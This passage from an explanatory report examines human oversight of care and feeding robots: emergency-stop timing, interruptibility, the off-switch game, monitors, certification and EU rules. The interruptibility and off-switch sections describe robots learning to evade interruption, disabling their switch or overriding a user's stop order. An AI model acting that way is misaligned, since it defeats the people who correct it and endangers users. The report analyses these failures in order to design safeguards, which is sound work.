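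Later work found a similar problem in a setting closer to care. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted what a person remembered. Participants were more likely to follow the robot, and many did so even when they suspected a malfunction or outside interference. This happened whether the robot's communication was low or high in transparency. So if a robot insisted that a user had already taken their medicine, an explanation might do little to encourage the user to check.

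People trust a robot less after some kinds of failure. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), people watched videos of a robot moving objects and then chose whether to bet on its next attempt or on a fair coin. Their confidence fell greatly after slips, in which the robot carries out the right plan badly, and lapses, in which it skips a step. Dropping a spoon would probably have the same effect, but if a robot smoothly serves scalding soup, an observer sees no reason to doubt it until the soup reaches the user's mouth.

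### How far a spoon travels before someone stops it

Suppose a caregiver needs one second to notice that the spoon is heading for the user's cheek and half a second to press the stop button. A spoon moving at 0.1 m/s travels 15 cm in that time, before the arm begins to brake. If the spoon starts 5 cm from the cheek, it would have to move at 3.3 cm/s or less for the caregiver to have any chance of stopping it before contact.

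A remote operator has less time. If the video takes 0.2 seconds to reach the operator and the stop command takes 0.2 seconds to return, the spoon travels 19 cm. The spoon is also 2 cm further along than it appears on the screen, so the operator may think there is still room to stop it when there is not.

The estimate of 1.5 seconds assumes that the person is watching and does not hesitate. In *Mirror Eyes* (Krüger, Tanneberg and colleagues, 2025), 33 people watched a robot put objects on plates and were asked to say "stop" if it made a mistake. When it went for the wrong object, they stopped it an average of 5.5 seconds after the action began. The fastest took less than 3 seconds and the slowest nearly 13. These times include a period before the error became apparent, so they overstate reaction time. However, the robot moved with the same timing in every trial, so the spread comes mainly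 from differences between people. In the ten seconds between the fastest and slowest responses, a feeding robot's spoon would travel a metre.

In half of the trials, the robot's eyes showed a reflection of the object or place it was attending to. This reduced the average to 4.7 seconds for a wrong object and from 15.8 to 14.6 seconds for a wrong plate. Most participants appeared to notice the robot looking at the wrong plate well before its arm moved there, but they waited for the movement before intervening. Showing the robot's next step is useful, but people seem reluctant to stop a robot that hasn't yet done anything wrong.

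Reluctance can also delay someone whose only job is to press the button. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a session in which an operator held her hand over an emergency button while a robot moved beside a dancer. She pressed it when the robot turned quickly towards the dancer's legs. Afterwards she said she had been unsure whether she had pressed it properly and had worried about interrupting the dancer's enjoyment. A caregiver might similarly hesitate to interrupt a pleasant lunch. Practice with the button would help, and so would a pause that is easy to undo.

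Users with only an emergency stop also pressed it late in Rafiq and colleagues' dressing trials. Automatic limits are better for dangers that develop within a second or two. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) cites a study which concluded that, for automation in general, a machine may be better at handling time-critical failures, but a person should handle most others.

### Choosing what to do

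The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that automation leaves people with two kinds of task, monitoring the machine and taking over from it. *Performance Monitoring Applied to System Supervision* links this change of role to a loss of awareness of what the machine is doing. According to *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*, people who have only been watching may then struggle to find the cause of a failure and choose the right response.

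A feeding robot's arm could stop with the spoon against the user's teeth. The caregiver would then have to work out whether the user has bitten down, whether the arm is still pushing, and whether to withdraw it or hold it still. If the caregiver last steered the arm in a training session six months ago, taking full control could make things worse. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* describes a vicious circle in which people lose skills because the machine does the work, then depend on it more because they have lost those skills.

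People physically helped the coffee robot after 44% of its errors, for example by putting a cup in place. The robot could not recognise this help, and some of it caused further errors. Similarly, a caregiver who moves the soup bowl closer to help a feeding arm could cause it to scoop in the wrong place.

The single "stop" command described earlier makes the choice easier, but a fixed response can still be wrong. When told to "stop", Krüger and colleagues' robot puts down whatever it is holding before it halts. That is sensible if it has picked up the wrong bottle, but not if it is about to put the bottle down on someone's hand.

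Supervising several robots adds the problem of which one to help first. Suppose a remote operator looks after ten feeding robots, each of which needs help 5% of the time. If they need help independently, the chance that at least one of the other nine also needs it when one robot calls is

$$1 - 0.95^9 \approx 37\%$$

The operator also has to find out who the user is, what the robot was doing and what went wrong. A faulty software update could make all ten robots call the operator at the same time. One operator can reasonably help several users whose spoons come up empty, but each robot needs its own protection against moving the spoon too far.

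### Robots that learn from being interrupted

A robot that keeps learning during use may learn to avoid interruptions. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that earn more reward. Carrying in a box from outside earns 1, and sorting a box indoors earns 0.6. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down outside and carries it in, so it earns nothing. If each trip counts as one step, a trip earns 0.5 on average, which is less than sorting earns, so the robot learns to stay indoors.

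The same effect could be dangerous during feeding. Suppose a robot earns a reward for each spoonful it delivers. The user stops some of the slow approaches but cannot react in time to the fast ones. Fast approaches then earn more reward, so the robot learns to move the spoon too quickly for the user to stop it. This can happen even if the robot's objective doesn't include the stop button.

Whether the robot learns to avoid interruptions depends on the learning rule. Orseau and Armstrong compare two standard rules, Q-learning and Sarsa. Each estimates a value $Q(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. After the action earns a reward $r$ and leads to a new state $s'$, the two rules move this estimate towards different targets:

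$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') \qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s',a_{\text{next}})$$

Here $\gamma$ reduces the weight of later rewards, and $a_{\text{next}}$ is the action the robot actually takes next. Q-learning updates its estimate using the best available next action, even when a person forces the robot to stop. Sarsa uses the forced stop, so it learns a lower value for situations where people often intervene. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for finishing an approach, but a person stops half of its attempts. Ignoring $\gamma$, Q-learning values the approach at about 1 and Sarsa at about 0.5.

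Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, meaning that in the long run it learns to act as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. Sarsa is not, but it can be made safely interruptible with a small change, which is to update it using the action the robot would have chosen instead of the one a person forced on it.

The conditions of the proof are a poor fit for care. The robot must keep trying every action in every state, which nobody should allow near a user's face. To make this possible, it must also ignore some presses of the stop button, although the share it ignores shrinks towards zero. Ignoring even occasional presses would be unacceptable on a feeding arm. The result also holds only in the long run, so the robot could learn to avoid interruptions in the meantime.

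The proof also does not cover every kind of learning. Orseau and Armstrong left open whether methods that adjust a policy directly can easily be made safely interruptible. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) groups one such family, policy-gradient methods, with Sarsa, as algorithms that are not safely interruptible as they stand but can sometimes be modified to be. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extends the theory to several agents learning at the same time, where interruptions can change what the whole group learns.

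If developers train a policy on demonstrations and then leave it unchanged, it cannot learn from interruptions during use. The problem can return when they retrain it on recordings from people's homes. Deleting the interrupted runs may not solve it. Orseau and Armstrong warn that this can also bias the training. In the feeding example, it would remove many of the slow approaches and keep the fast ones.

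Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the designers have specified the reward correctly, so an interruption contains no information about what the robot should do. In care, it often does. If a user stops the arm because it comes too close to their eyes, the robot should learn to take another path.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats a person's decision to stop the robot as evidence about what the person wants. The robot in the paper tries to do what is best for the person but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

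Suppose the robot estimates a 70% chance that the user wants another spoonful. Feeding the user is worth +1 if they want it and −2 if they do not. The three options are then worth:

- Acting at once: $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times (-2) = 0.1$
- Switching off: $0$
- Letting an error-free person decide: $0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7$

The robot does better by letting the person decide, because the person prevents the bad outcome and allows the good one. It therefore has no reason to disable the switch.

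If the person makes the wrong choice in a fraction $e$ of cases, deferring is worth

$$0.7(1-e) - 0.6e = 0.7 - 1.3e$$

This falls below 0.1, the value of acting at once, when the person is wrong more than about 46% of the time. That leaves a lot of room for human error, but the room shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's confidence that the user wants the spoonful | Value of acting at once | Value of deferring to an error-free person | Error rate above which deferring no longer pays |
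|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.10 | 0.70 | 46% |
| 95% | 0.85 | 0.95 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 2.0% |

An overconfident robot is therefore hard to correct. The severity of the harm also matters. If the designers scored an unwanted spoonful at −50 instead of −2 because it could make the user choke, even the robot with 99% confidence would do better to defer as long as the person's error rate was below about 34%.

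If a supervisor misses every danger and never presses the stop button, deferring to them is worth exactly as much to the robot as acting at once. The robot then gains nothing by disabling the button, but the user gets no protection. Needless stops reduce the value of deferring. A user whose muscle spasms often trigger the button could therefore give a robot that weighs these options a reason to ignore it, even though the user's judgement is good.

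Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car to show a big red off switch to an unaccompanied toddler on the way to preschool, because the toddler's judgement is poor. They add that this reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability. A feeding robot, likewise, must not treat weak or clumsy movements as a sign of poor judgement.

The game is a simplified model of a single decision, in which the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a robot with other sources might gain by disabling the switch, learning more and then deciding for itself. Designers cannot solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) shows that when people are not fully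 rational, the robot must be uncertain to leave its off switch alone, although uncertainty may not be enough.

A policy that only imitates demonstrations does not compare these options, so the off-switch game is more relevant to a planner that estimates what the user wants and decides whether to ask.

### When disobedience does better

People sometimes give orders that work against their own aims. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that uses a person's past orders to estimate what they value. If the person is not perfectly rational and the robot's model is correct, the robot can do better by acting on this estimate than by following every order. As it learns, it increasingly follows only the orders that are best for the person. For example, a feeding robot might correctly ignore "faster" if the user pressed the wrong button.

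A robot that sometimes disobeys can do better than one that always obeys, but this depends on it considering everything the person cares about. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, a robot whose model left out some of these factors disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. Suppose a feeding robot's model includes hunger and spills but not nausea. If a user who has eaten very little feels nauseous and says "stop", the robot may treat the order as a mistake. In the simulations, adding irrelevant factors to the model did less harm than leaving out relevant ones. The robot obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

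Milli and colleagues also propose a way to detect a poor model. The robot obeys every order for an initial period (ten orders in their test) and calculates how often its model would have matched a person's first order. If the two often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot should keep obeying. Overall, they advise erring towards obedience until such models are much better. This is particularly sensible for orders to stop a feeding robot, since a needless stop usually only delays the meal.

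Given these concerns, a stop should not depend on the robot's reasoning. A separate circuit can cut the power or start a fixed retreat whatever the learned policy calculates. This design makes immediate compliance much easier to verify.

However, a policy can still learn behaviour that makes a hardware stop button useless. In the earlier example, the button works, but the spoon arrives before anyone can press it. A speed limit outside the policy's control would prevent that. In ordinary tasks, a robot still has to estimate what the user wants, because orders such as "a bit lower" need interpretation.

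### Using interventions as training data

Interventions can improve a robot as well as stop it. In human-gated imitation learning, a person watches the robot and takes over whenever they think it necessary. Developers then retrain the policy with the corrections added to its training data. This addresses the compounding errors of learned policies, because the corrections come from situations where the policy has already gone wrong.

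The drawback is that someone has to watch all the time. In robot-gated learning, a monitor decides when to ask for help. Liu, Dass and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Runtime Monitoring with Interactive Imitation Learning*, combined the two approaches:

1. In the first round, a person watches the robot continuously and takes over when necessary.
2. The software labels the moments just before each takeover as failures and trains a monitor to recognise them.
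3. In later rounds, a world model predicts what the robot's next ten steps will lead to. If the result looks unfamiliar or resembles a failure, the robot asks for supervision.
4. After each round, the developers retrain the policy and the monitor on all the data.

This avoids a serious problem with failure monitors in care, because the monitor can learn from near misses and nobody has to be injured. The table compares its success rates in the third round with those of ThriftyDAgger, an earlier method that also asks for help. Both include the person's assistance, with a similar number of interventions:

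| Task | Liu and colleagues | ThriftyDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Nut assembly, simulated | 100% | 88.1% |
| Threading, simulated | 98.7% | 77.5% |
| Packing coffee pods, real robot | 92.5% | 57.5% |
| Assembling gears, real robot | 82.9% | 70.0% |

The monitor still often disagreed with the person. Of the moments that either marked as failing, both marked only 21 to 32%, although the alternatives did worse. Only one person took part in each task, and the tasks were slow, with mistakes that were easy to correct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that both facts limit how far the results apply.

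More recent evidence suggests that asking for help early enough is still difficult. *EgoOddball* (2026), a study of camera-based failure monitors, found a small improvement in prediction but could not confirm that the monitors give useful warning when a failure begins. It recommends counting warning time only from when the software has processed the images and delivered the alert. If the caregiver is in the next room, the time needed to reach the table should also be subtracted.

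Learning from interventions also depends on the supervisor's attention. Suppose a policy makes 100 dangerous approaches and an attentive caregiver stops 90 of them. The other ten enter the training data as normal. If a distracted caregiver stops only 50, the software treats the other 50 as acceptable. A monitor trained on this data may then ask for help less often, which gives the caregiver less reason to watch. Late interventions have a similar effect, because the software labels only the last moments before the takeover as a failure and treats the start of the problem as normal.

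### Fewer failures and less attention

As a robot improves, its supervisor gets less practice. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* reports that operators of systems that fail once in ten million hours tend to underestimate the possibility of an error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) similarly describes how programmers who supervise AI agents (software that carries out tasks by itself) become less able to find even simple errors when the agents rarely need help.

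Seeing a failure can restore attention, but perhaps only briefly. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people reviewed AI agents' work, which sometimes contained hidden defects. They resolved 12 of 24 defects immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The samples are small and the study did not involve robots, but the result suggests that an annual safety drill would do little to keep a caregiver alert.

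A better robot can make the user safer even if the caregiver pays less attention. Suppose one spoonful in 100 is dangerous and the caregiver misses 10% of the dangerous ones, so one spoonful in 1,000 is dangerous and missed. If an improved policy makes only one spoonful in 1,000 dangerous but the caregiver now misses half of those, the combined rate falls to one in 2,000. The tenfold improvement in the policy has only halved the risk. If the developers had also let the arm move faster because a person was supervising it, the user could be worse off than before.

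Designers can make a robot perform some movements only while a person actively permits them, as the head-worn controller described earlier does. If a user gets distracted and stops giving permission, the spoon stops, so nobody has to notice a rare danger and react to it. But holding a switch or tilting one's head for every spoonful is tiring, and many people use a feeding robot because such movements are difficult for them.

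## What can be proved, and what standards and laws require

Because a caregiver or user may react too late, a feeding arm has to rely on automatic safety functions, such as a protective stop that triggers at a force limit. Anyone can check that this stop works today by pressing on the spoon, but showing how rarely it will fail over years of use is much harder.

### Performance levels

ISO 13849, the standard on the safety-related parts of machine controls, grades safety functions by how rarely they fail dangerously. A failure is dangerous if it leaves the function unable to act when needed. A force sensor stuck at zero is a dangerous failure, while one that reads too high only causes needless stops.

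| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour | Average time between failures in continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 to 11 years |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 to 38 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 to 114 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 to 1,140 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 to 11,400 years |

These figures count failures of the safety function, not injuries. A stuck sensor hurts nobody until the arm also pushes too hard.

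The required level depends on how severe the injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could avoid it. If exposure is frequent and the injury could be serious, ISO 13849's method gives level d when the person can usually avoid the danger and level e when they hardly can. The same arm might therefore need level e instead of d when it is used beside someone who cannot pull their head back.

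### Why the calculation works for a relay

Suppose a relay that cuts motor power sticks once in a million hours, a rate its maker knows from testing many relays of the same type. The designers fit two relays in series, so either can cut the power. A daily self-test detects a stuck relay, and the arm then won't start until someone replaces the relay. The pair fails only if both relays stick on the same day or a shared cause, such as overheating, disables both.

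Let $\lambda$ be the failure rate of one relay, $T$ the 24 hours between tests and $\beta$ the share of failures that affect both relays, here 2%. The pair's failure rate is roughly

$$\lambda^2 T + \beta\lambda = 2.4\times10^{-11} + 2\times10^{-8} \text{ per hour}$$

This is about one failure in 50 million hours, which is within the range for level e. Nearly all of the remaining risk comes from shared causes, so testing the relays more often would hardly help.

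The same calculation does not work for a neural network that recognises coughing. The network makes the same mistake whenever it receives the same images, so its failure rate depends on how often such images occur in a particular home, not on wear. A second copy of the network makes the same mistakes, so $\beta$ is 100% and the copy adds no protection. A differently trained network may help, but the two could fail on some of the same images, and there is no accepted value of $\beta$ for such a pair.

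Self-testing has a similar weakness. It can detect a damaged memory chip, but not an undamaged network's misreading of an unusual cough, because the robot has no correct answer to compare with. Engineers can therefore use this method to calculate how often the computer running the network will fail, but not how often the network will misread its inputs.

### Three million hours without a failure

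The obvious alternative is to run the robot and count failures. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of seeing none in $T$ hours is $e^{-\lambda T}$. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below $\lambda$, this probability must be at most 5%:

$$e^{-\lambda T} \le 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad T \ge \frac{\ln 20}{\lambda} \approx \frac{3}{\lambda}$$

The upper limit of level d is one failure in a million hours. By this calculation, showing that a robot meets that limit takes about 3 million hours without a failure (the figure given in the discussion of supervisors), or some 340 years on one robot. Level e would take at least 3,400 years. If the robot fails once during the test, level d requires 4.7 million hours.

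A fleet of a thousand feeding arms, each running for an hour and a half a day, would accumulate 3 million hours in five and a half years. Pooling these hours assumes that every arm runs the same software, that future homes resemble the present ones and that someone notices every failure. If the developers retrained the policy every three months and restarted the count, each version would reach only about 137,000 hours, which would support no more than level a even without a failure. The users would also bear the risk of the test. If the true rate were one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, the fleet would have about 30 of them in 3 million hours.

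Simulation is much faster and endangers nobody. A thousand simulated arms running at ten times normal speed would need less than two weeks. But the simulator has to include the dangerous situations and produce them about as often as they really occur. If it leaves out a kind of coughing fit that happens once in 100,000 hours, and the robot always responds wrongly to it, the real failure rate is at least ten times the limit for level d, however many simulated hours the developers collect.

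Formal proof avoids counting altogether, but only for a small component and only if the mathematical model matches the real machine. A complete safety function also needs sensors and a way to stop the motion, and the failure rates add up:

$$\lambda_{\text{total}} \approx \lambda_{\text{sensing}} + \lambda_{\text{logic}} + \lambda_{\text{stopping}}$$

Proving the logic correct removes most of the middle term, but if a learned camera system misses people at a rate of 10⁻⁴ per hour, the total is still at least 10⁻⁴ per hour. The total is unknown if any term is unknown, as the balancing policy's term is in the Siemens stop chain.

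The most flexible approach is a safety case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to its evidence. The main claim for a feeding arm might be that it will not injure the user's mouth by pressing too hard. This could rest on narrower claims that the force sensor is accurate, that the force limit is low enough for this user, that the arm stops quickly and that it can then withdraw the spoon. Each narrower claim needs its own evidence, which could be a proof, a test or a medical examination.

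A safety case makes gaps easier to find because a reviewer can ask what supports each claim. But it relies on the list of claims being complete, and the people who write it usually want to conclude that the robot is safe. If a case depends on ten independent assumptions, each 99% likely to be true, there is still about a 10% chance that at least one is false. Such a case can justify careful use, but it would be misleading to present it as proof of a failure rate as low as one in a million hours.

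### Which evidence is scarce

Proofs, simulations, laboratory trials and home use establish different things. Rashid's proofs show that a monitor responds correctly to a given risk rating, but not that the rating is right. RESCUE precisely measured the downside of false alarms, but only in simulation. Hao and colleagues tested dressing on real people's arms, but the participants were young adults who could object or pull away.

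Evidence from disabled people using robots at home is by far the scarcest. The two home feeding studies described earlier covered 16 meals eaten by three people. Even if nobody was hurt and both studies used the same robot, 16 meals could rule out only injury rates above about one in every six meals.

Small home studies are still valuable because they reveal hazards that a laboratory may not, such as the poor lighting and the network fault in those two studies. Developers can add both conditions to simulations and safety cases. Even home studies rarely include people who cannot speak or who have dementia, although these people may be the least able to correct a robot's mistakes.

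### The rules in December 2026

Standards are voluntary, but some have legal weight in the European Union. If a machine follows a harmonised standard (one listed in the EU's Official Journal), the authorities presume it meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

| Rule | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Revision of ISO 13482 | Service robots, but not industrial or medical uses | Final draft in June 2026 |
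| ISO 25785-1 | Balancing robots in industrial workplaces | Committee draft in June 2026 |
| EU Machinery Regulation | Machines sold in the EU, including those for consumers | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | High-risk AI in machines | Due to apply by 2 August 2028 |
| Article 14 of the EU AI Act | Human oversight of high-risk AI, including AI in some medical devices | Applies to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028 |

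ISO 13482 is the most relevant standard for a feeding or dressing robot that is not a medical device. In June 2026, ISO listed the revision as awaiting formal approval, after which it will replace the 2014 edition. The testing company Intertek refers to "EN ISO 13482:2026" in the description of its webinar *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. This suggests publication in 2026, but it is weaker evidence than a listing by ISO.

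ISO's 2024 draft has a clause on autonomous decisions and actions in its chapter on general safety requirements, alongside batteries, noise and collisions. Other clauses cover stopping functions, braking, moving the robot in an emergency and four operating modes: autonomous, semi-autonomous, manual and maintenance. A mandatory annex sets performance requirements for safety functions. The final wording may differ.

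ISO's draft standard for robots that need power to stay upright is ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it does not apply to a humanoid that helps someone at home. It also excludes exoskeletons, and it refers to ISO 13482 for robots outside industry. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) reported in September that a review of five ISO texts on humanoid and legged robots had found none of them published.

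### Stopping and override under the Machinery Regulation

The European Union's Machinery Regulation sets detailed, binding rules on stopping. A machine must have a normal stop that takes priority over the start control. It must also have an emergency stop, unless one would not reduce the risk. The emergency stop must work as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and releasing it must not restart the machine. Manufacturers must treat the emergency stop as a backup to other protection.

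The emergency stop may trigger protective movements where necessary, so an arm may withdraw the spoon or a humanoid may lower itself to its knees. After a normal stop, power to the motors must be cut. If the machine needs to keep its power on, it must monitor and maintain the stopped state. Keeping the power on is the only realistic option for a robot that is still balancing.

The Regulation's requirement that protective devices keep people from reaching moving parts suits personal care badly, because a feeding arm cannot meet it at the mouth. But the Regulation also requires manufacturers to adapt protection against contact to machines that interact with people, and it allows for cases where current technology cannot fully meet every objective. It therefore does not ban feeding robots, although their manufacturers will have to justify contact that a factory machine would prevent.

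The Regulation's rules on human attention are more helpful. Designers must avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration, which counts against any feeding robot that depends on a caregiver watching every spoonful. However, this duty protects the "operator", and a user with dementia who never touches the controls would be only an "exposed person" as the Regulation defines it.

The remote supervisory function of an autonomous mobile machine must not let a person do more than start the machine, stop it or move it to a safe position. The person must also be able to see, directly or by camera, where the machine is working. A remote operator would therefore need a separate control mode to steer a robot's spoon.

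Under the Regulation, neither a robot nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the robot is learning. A robot with self-evolving behaviour must also stay within its "defined task and movement space". This limit is clear for an arm that only feeds people, but much less clear for a VLA that accepts any instruction. A plan check could enforce the limit by refusing requests outside a fixed list, although the Regulation does not specifically require robots to check each plan.

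The main check the EU Regulation requires comes before sale. The manufacturer must assess the risks, including those from foreseeable software updates and changes in behaviour. According to the recitals, which explain the Regulation's aims, an unforeseen change to a machine requires a new conformity assessment if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk, and significant new protection is needed. Retraining a feeding policy could require a new assessment if, for example, the new version moves too fast for the existing protective stop.

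### Human oversight and medical devices

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, override its output and halt it in a safe state.

Article 14 of the AI Act no longer applies directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, moved machinery to a part of the Act where most of the high-risk rules do not apply. Instead, the European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which must apply by 2 August 2028. Until then, a feeding robot sold as a machine must meet the Machinery Regulation's general rules on stopping and control, but Article 14 adds no separate requirement.

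The French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP concluded in *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) that the change is meant to reorganise the duties without removing them, but that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* is more critical, because AI increasingly performs functions on which workers' lives depend. Both concerns are reasonable. The rules also matter to people who receive care at home, who are not workers.

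The 2026 amendment also narrowed the AI Act's definition of a safety component. AI that only assists users does not perform a safety function, but a component still counts if its failure endangers someone. A policy that moves a spoon into a person's mouth is hard to classify because it is meant to assist, but it could injure the person if it fails and an independent supervisor does not catch the failure.

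Some robots could also come under the AI Act because they recognise emotions, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. The rules for such uses apply from 2 December 2027. A care robot that infers fear from a user's face could therefore have to meet Article 14, even though it is also a machine.

Article 14 of the AI Act still applies directly to medical devices if their AI is high-risk. The Commission may limit duties that duplicate medical-device law, and it has until August 2027 to specify which. EU law classifies a device by the purpose its manufacturer intends, and compensating for a disability can be a medical purpose. Two identical feeding arms could therefore fall under different rules if one manufacturer sells its arm to people with paralysis and the other advertises its arm as a general dining aid. The medical version would also fall outside ISO 13482.

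The US rule for powered exoskeletons is more specific about override. Manufacturers must test commands and safeguards under worst-case conditions, verify any manual override controls, and provide clinical evidence and user training. This is a good model for other assistive robots because it requires both a button to trigger the override and evidence that the override works.

Many of the standards needed to apply these laws are missing. Only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, has appeared, according to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, last updated October 2026). IBF Solutions reported that the Commission planned to publish its guide to the Machinery Regulation in the last quarter of 2026 and had released some draft chapters by October.

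### Should a learned component perform a safety function?

Many safety engineers would keep learned components out of certified safety functions. They argue that a certified function needs a justified failure rate, and that nobody can justify one for a network whose mistakes depend on its inputs. In their view, a learned policy can perform the task and a learned monitor can add protection, but the certified stop must work without them. Ding and colleagues take a similar view of monitors that predict whether a humanoid can stop safely.

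The Machinery Regulation permits safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" based on machine learning, but the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains that an independent body must assess them. This requirement applies only to learned parts that perform safety functions. Manufacturers therefore have a practical reason to leave the feeding policy outside the safety function and use a conventional force limit, since this avoids the assessment.

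The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that continue to learn after sale, or it could also include networks that developers trained once and then fixed. The narrower reading fits the ordinary meaning of the words better, but it leaves out fixed networks, which developers are more likely to sell and which carry much the same risk of an unexplained mistake. A fixed network that detects people would still be subject to scrutiny, because the Regulation lists devices that detect people in a separate category. Manufacturers can assess these devices without an independent body only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements.

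This uncertainty led to a political dispute. Four industry associations asked the Commission to delay the rules on learned safety components by at least 24 months, according to IBF Solutions' *Joint industry statement on MR requirements*. The European Trade Union Confederation objected that independent assessment is crucial for machines with such components. The associations dropped their request in an updated position published in March 2026, without giving a reason.

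Supporters of certifying learned components make a good point that simple sensors cannot recognise some hazards. A force limit, for example, cannot detect that a user has started to choke. If the rules exclude a learned cough detector because it has no performance level, the user may have no automatic protection against choking.

They can also question whether failure-free hours are the right thing to count. A cough detector fails dangerously only when someone coughs, so developers can test it on coughs. If a user has a dangerous coughing fit once in 1,000 hours and the detector misses 1% of them, the rate of missed fits is

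$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-2} = 10^{-5} \text{ per hour}$$

The detector must catch about 300 coughing fits in a row to show, with 95% confidence, that it misses fewer than 1% of fits. It would have to catch about 3,000 in a row to show that it misses fewer than one fit in a million hours. Either test is far more practical than 340 years of operation.

This works only if the test fits are independent and resemble those the robot will meet. Three hundred recordings of ten people are not 300 independent tests, because the detector may still miss every cough of an eleventh person whose cough is weak or silent. Real fits are hard to record in frail users, and healthy volunteers who pretend to choke may look quite different. Developers must also know how often dangerous fits occur, and that rate changes as an illness progresses.

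The same reasoning applies to the claim by Sun and colleagues that their stoppability monitor meets SIL 2, which allows fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours. Even at its strictest setting, with a miss rate of 0.6%, the monitor would meet that limit only if the robot needed to stop while in an unstoppable state no more than about once in 6,000 hours. Such a low rate seems very unlikely for a robot that often has to stop, since more than a quarter of the evenly sampled states were unstoppable.

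For hazards that a simple sensor can detect, such as excessive force, it is clearly better to keep learned components out of the certified function. For choking, the realistic alternative to a learned detector is often a caregiver who may be in another room. An assessor could approve such a detector as additional protection, without a performance level but with a stated miss rate and a description of the people the developers tested it on. The manufacturer should then not use the detector to justify weakening the force limit, raising the spoon's speed or telling the caregiver that it is safe to leave.
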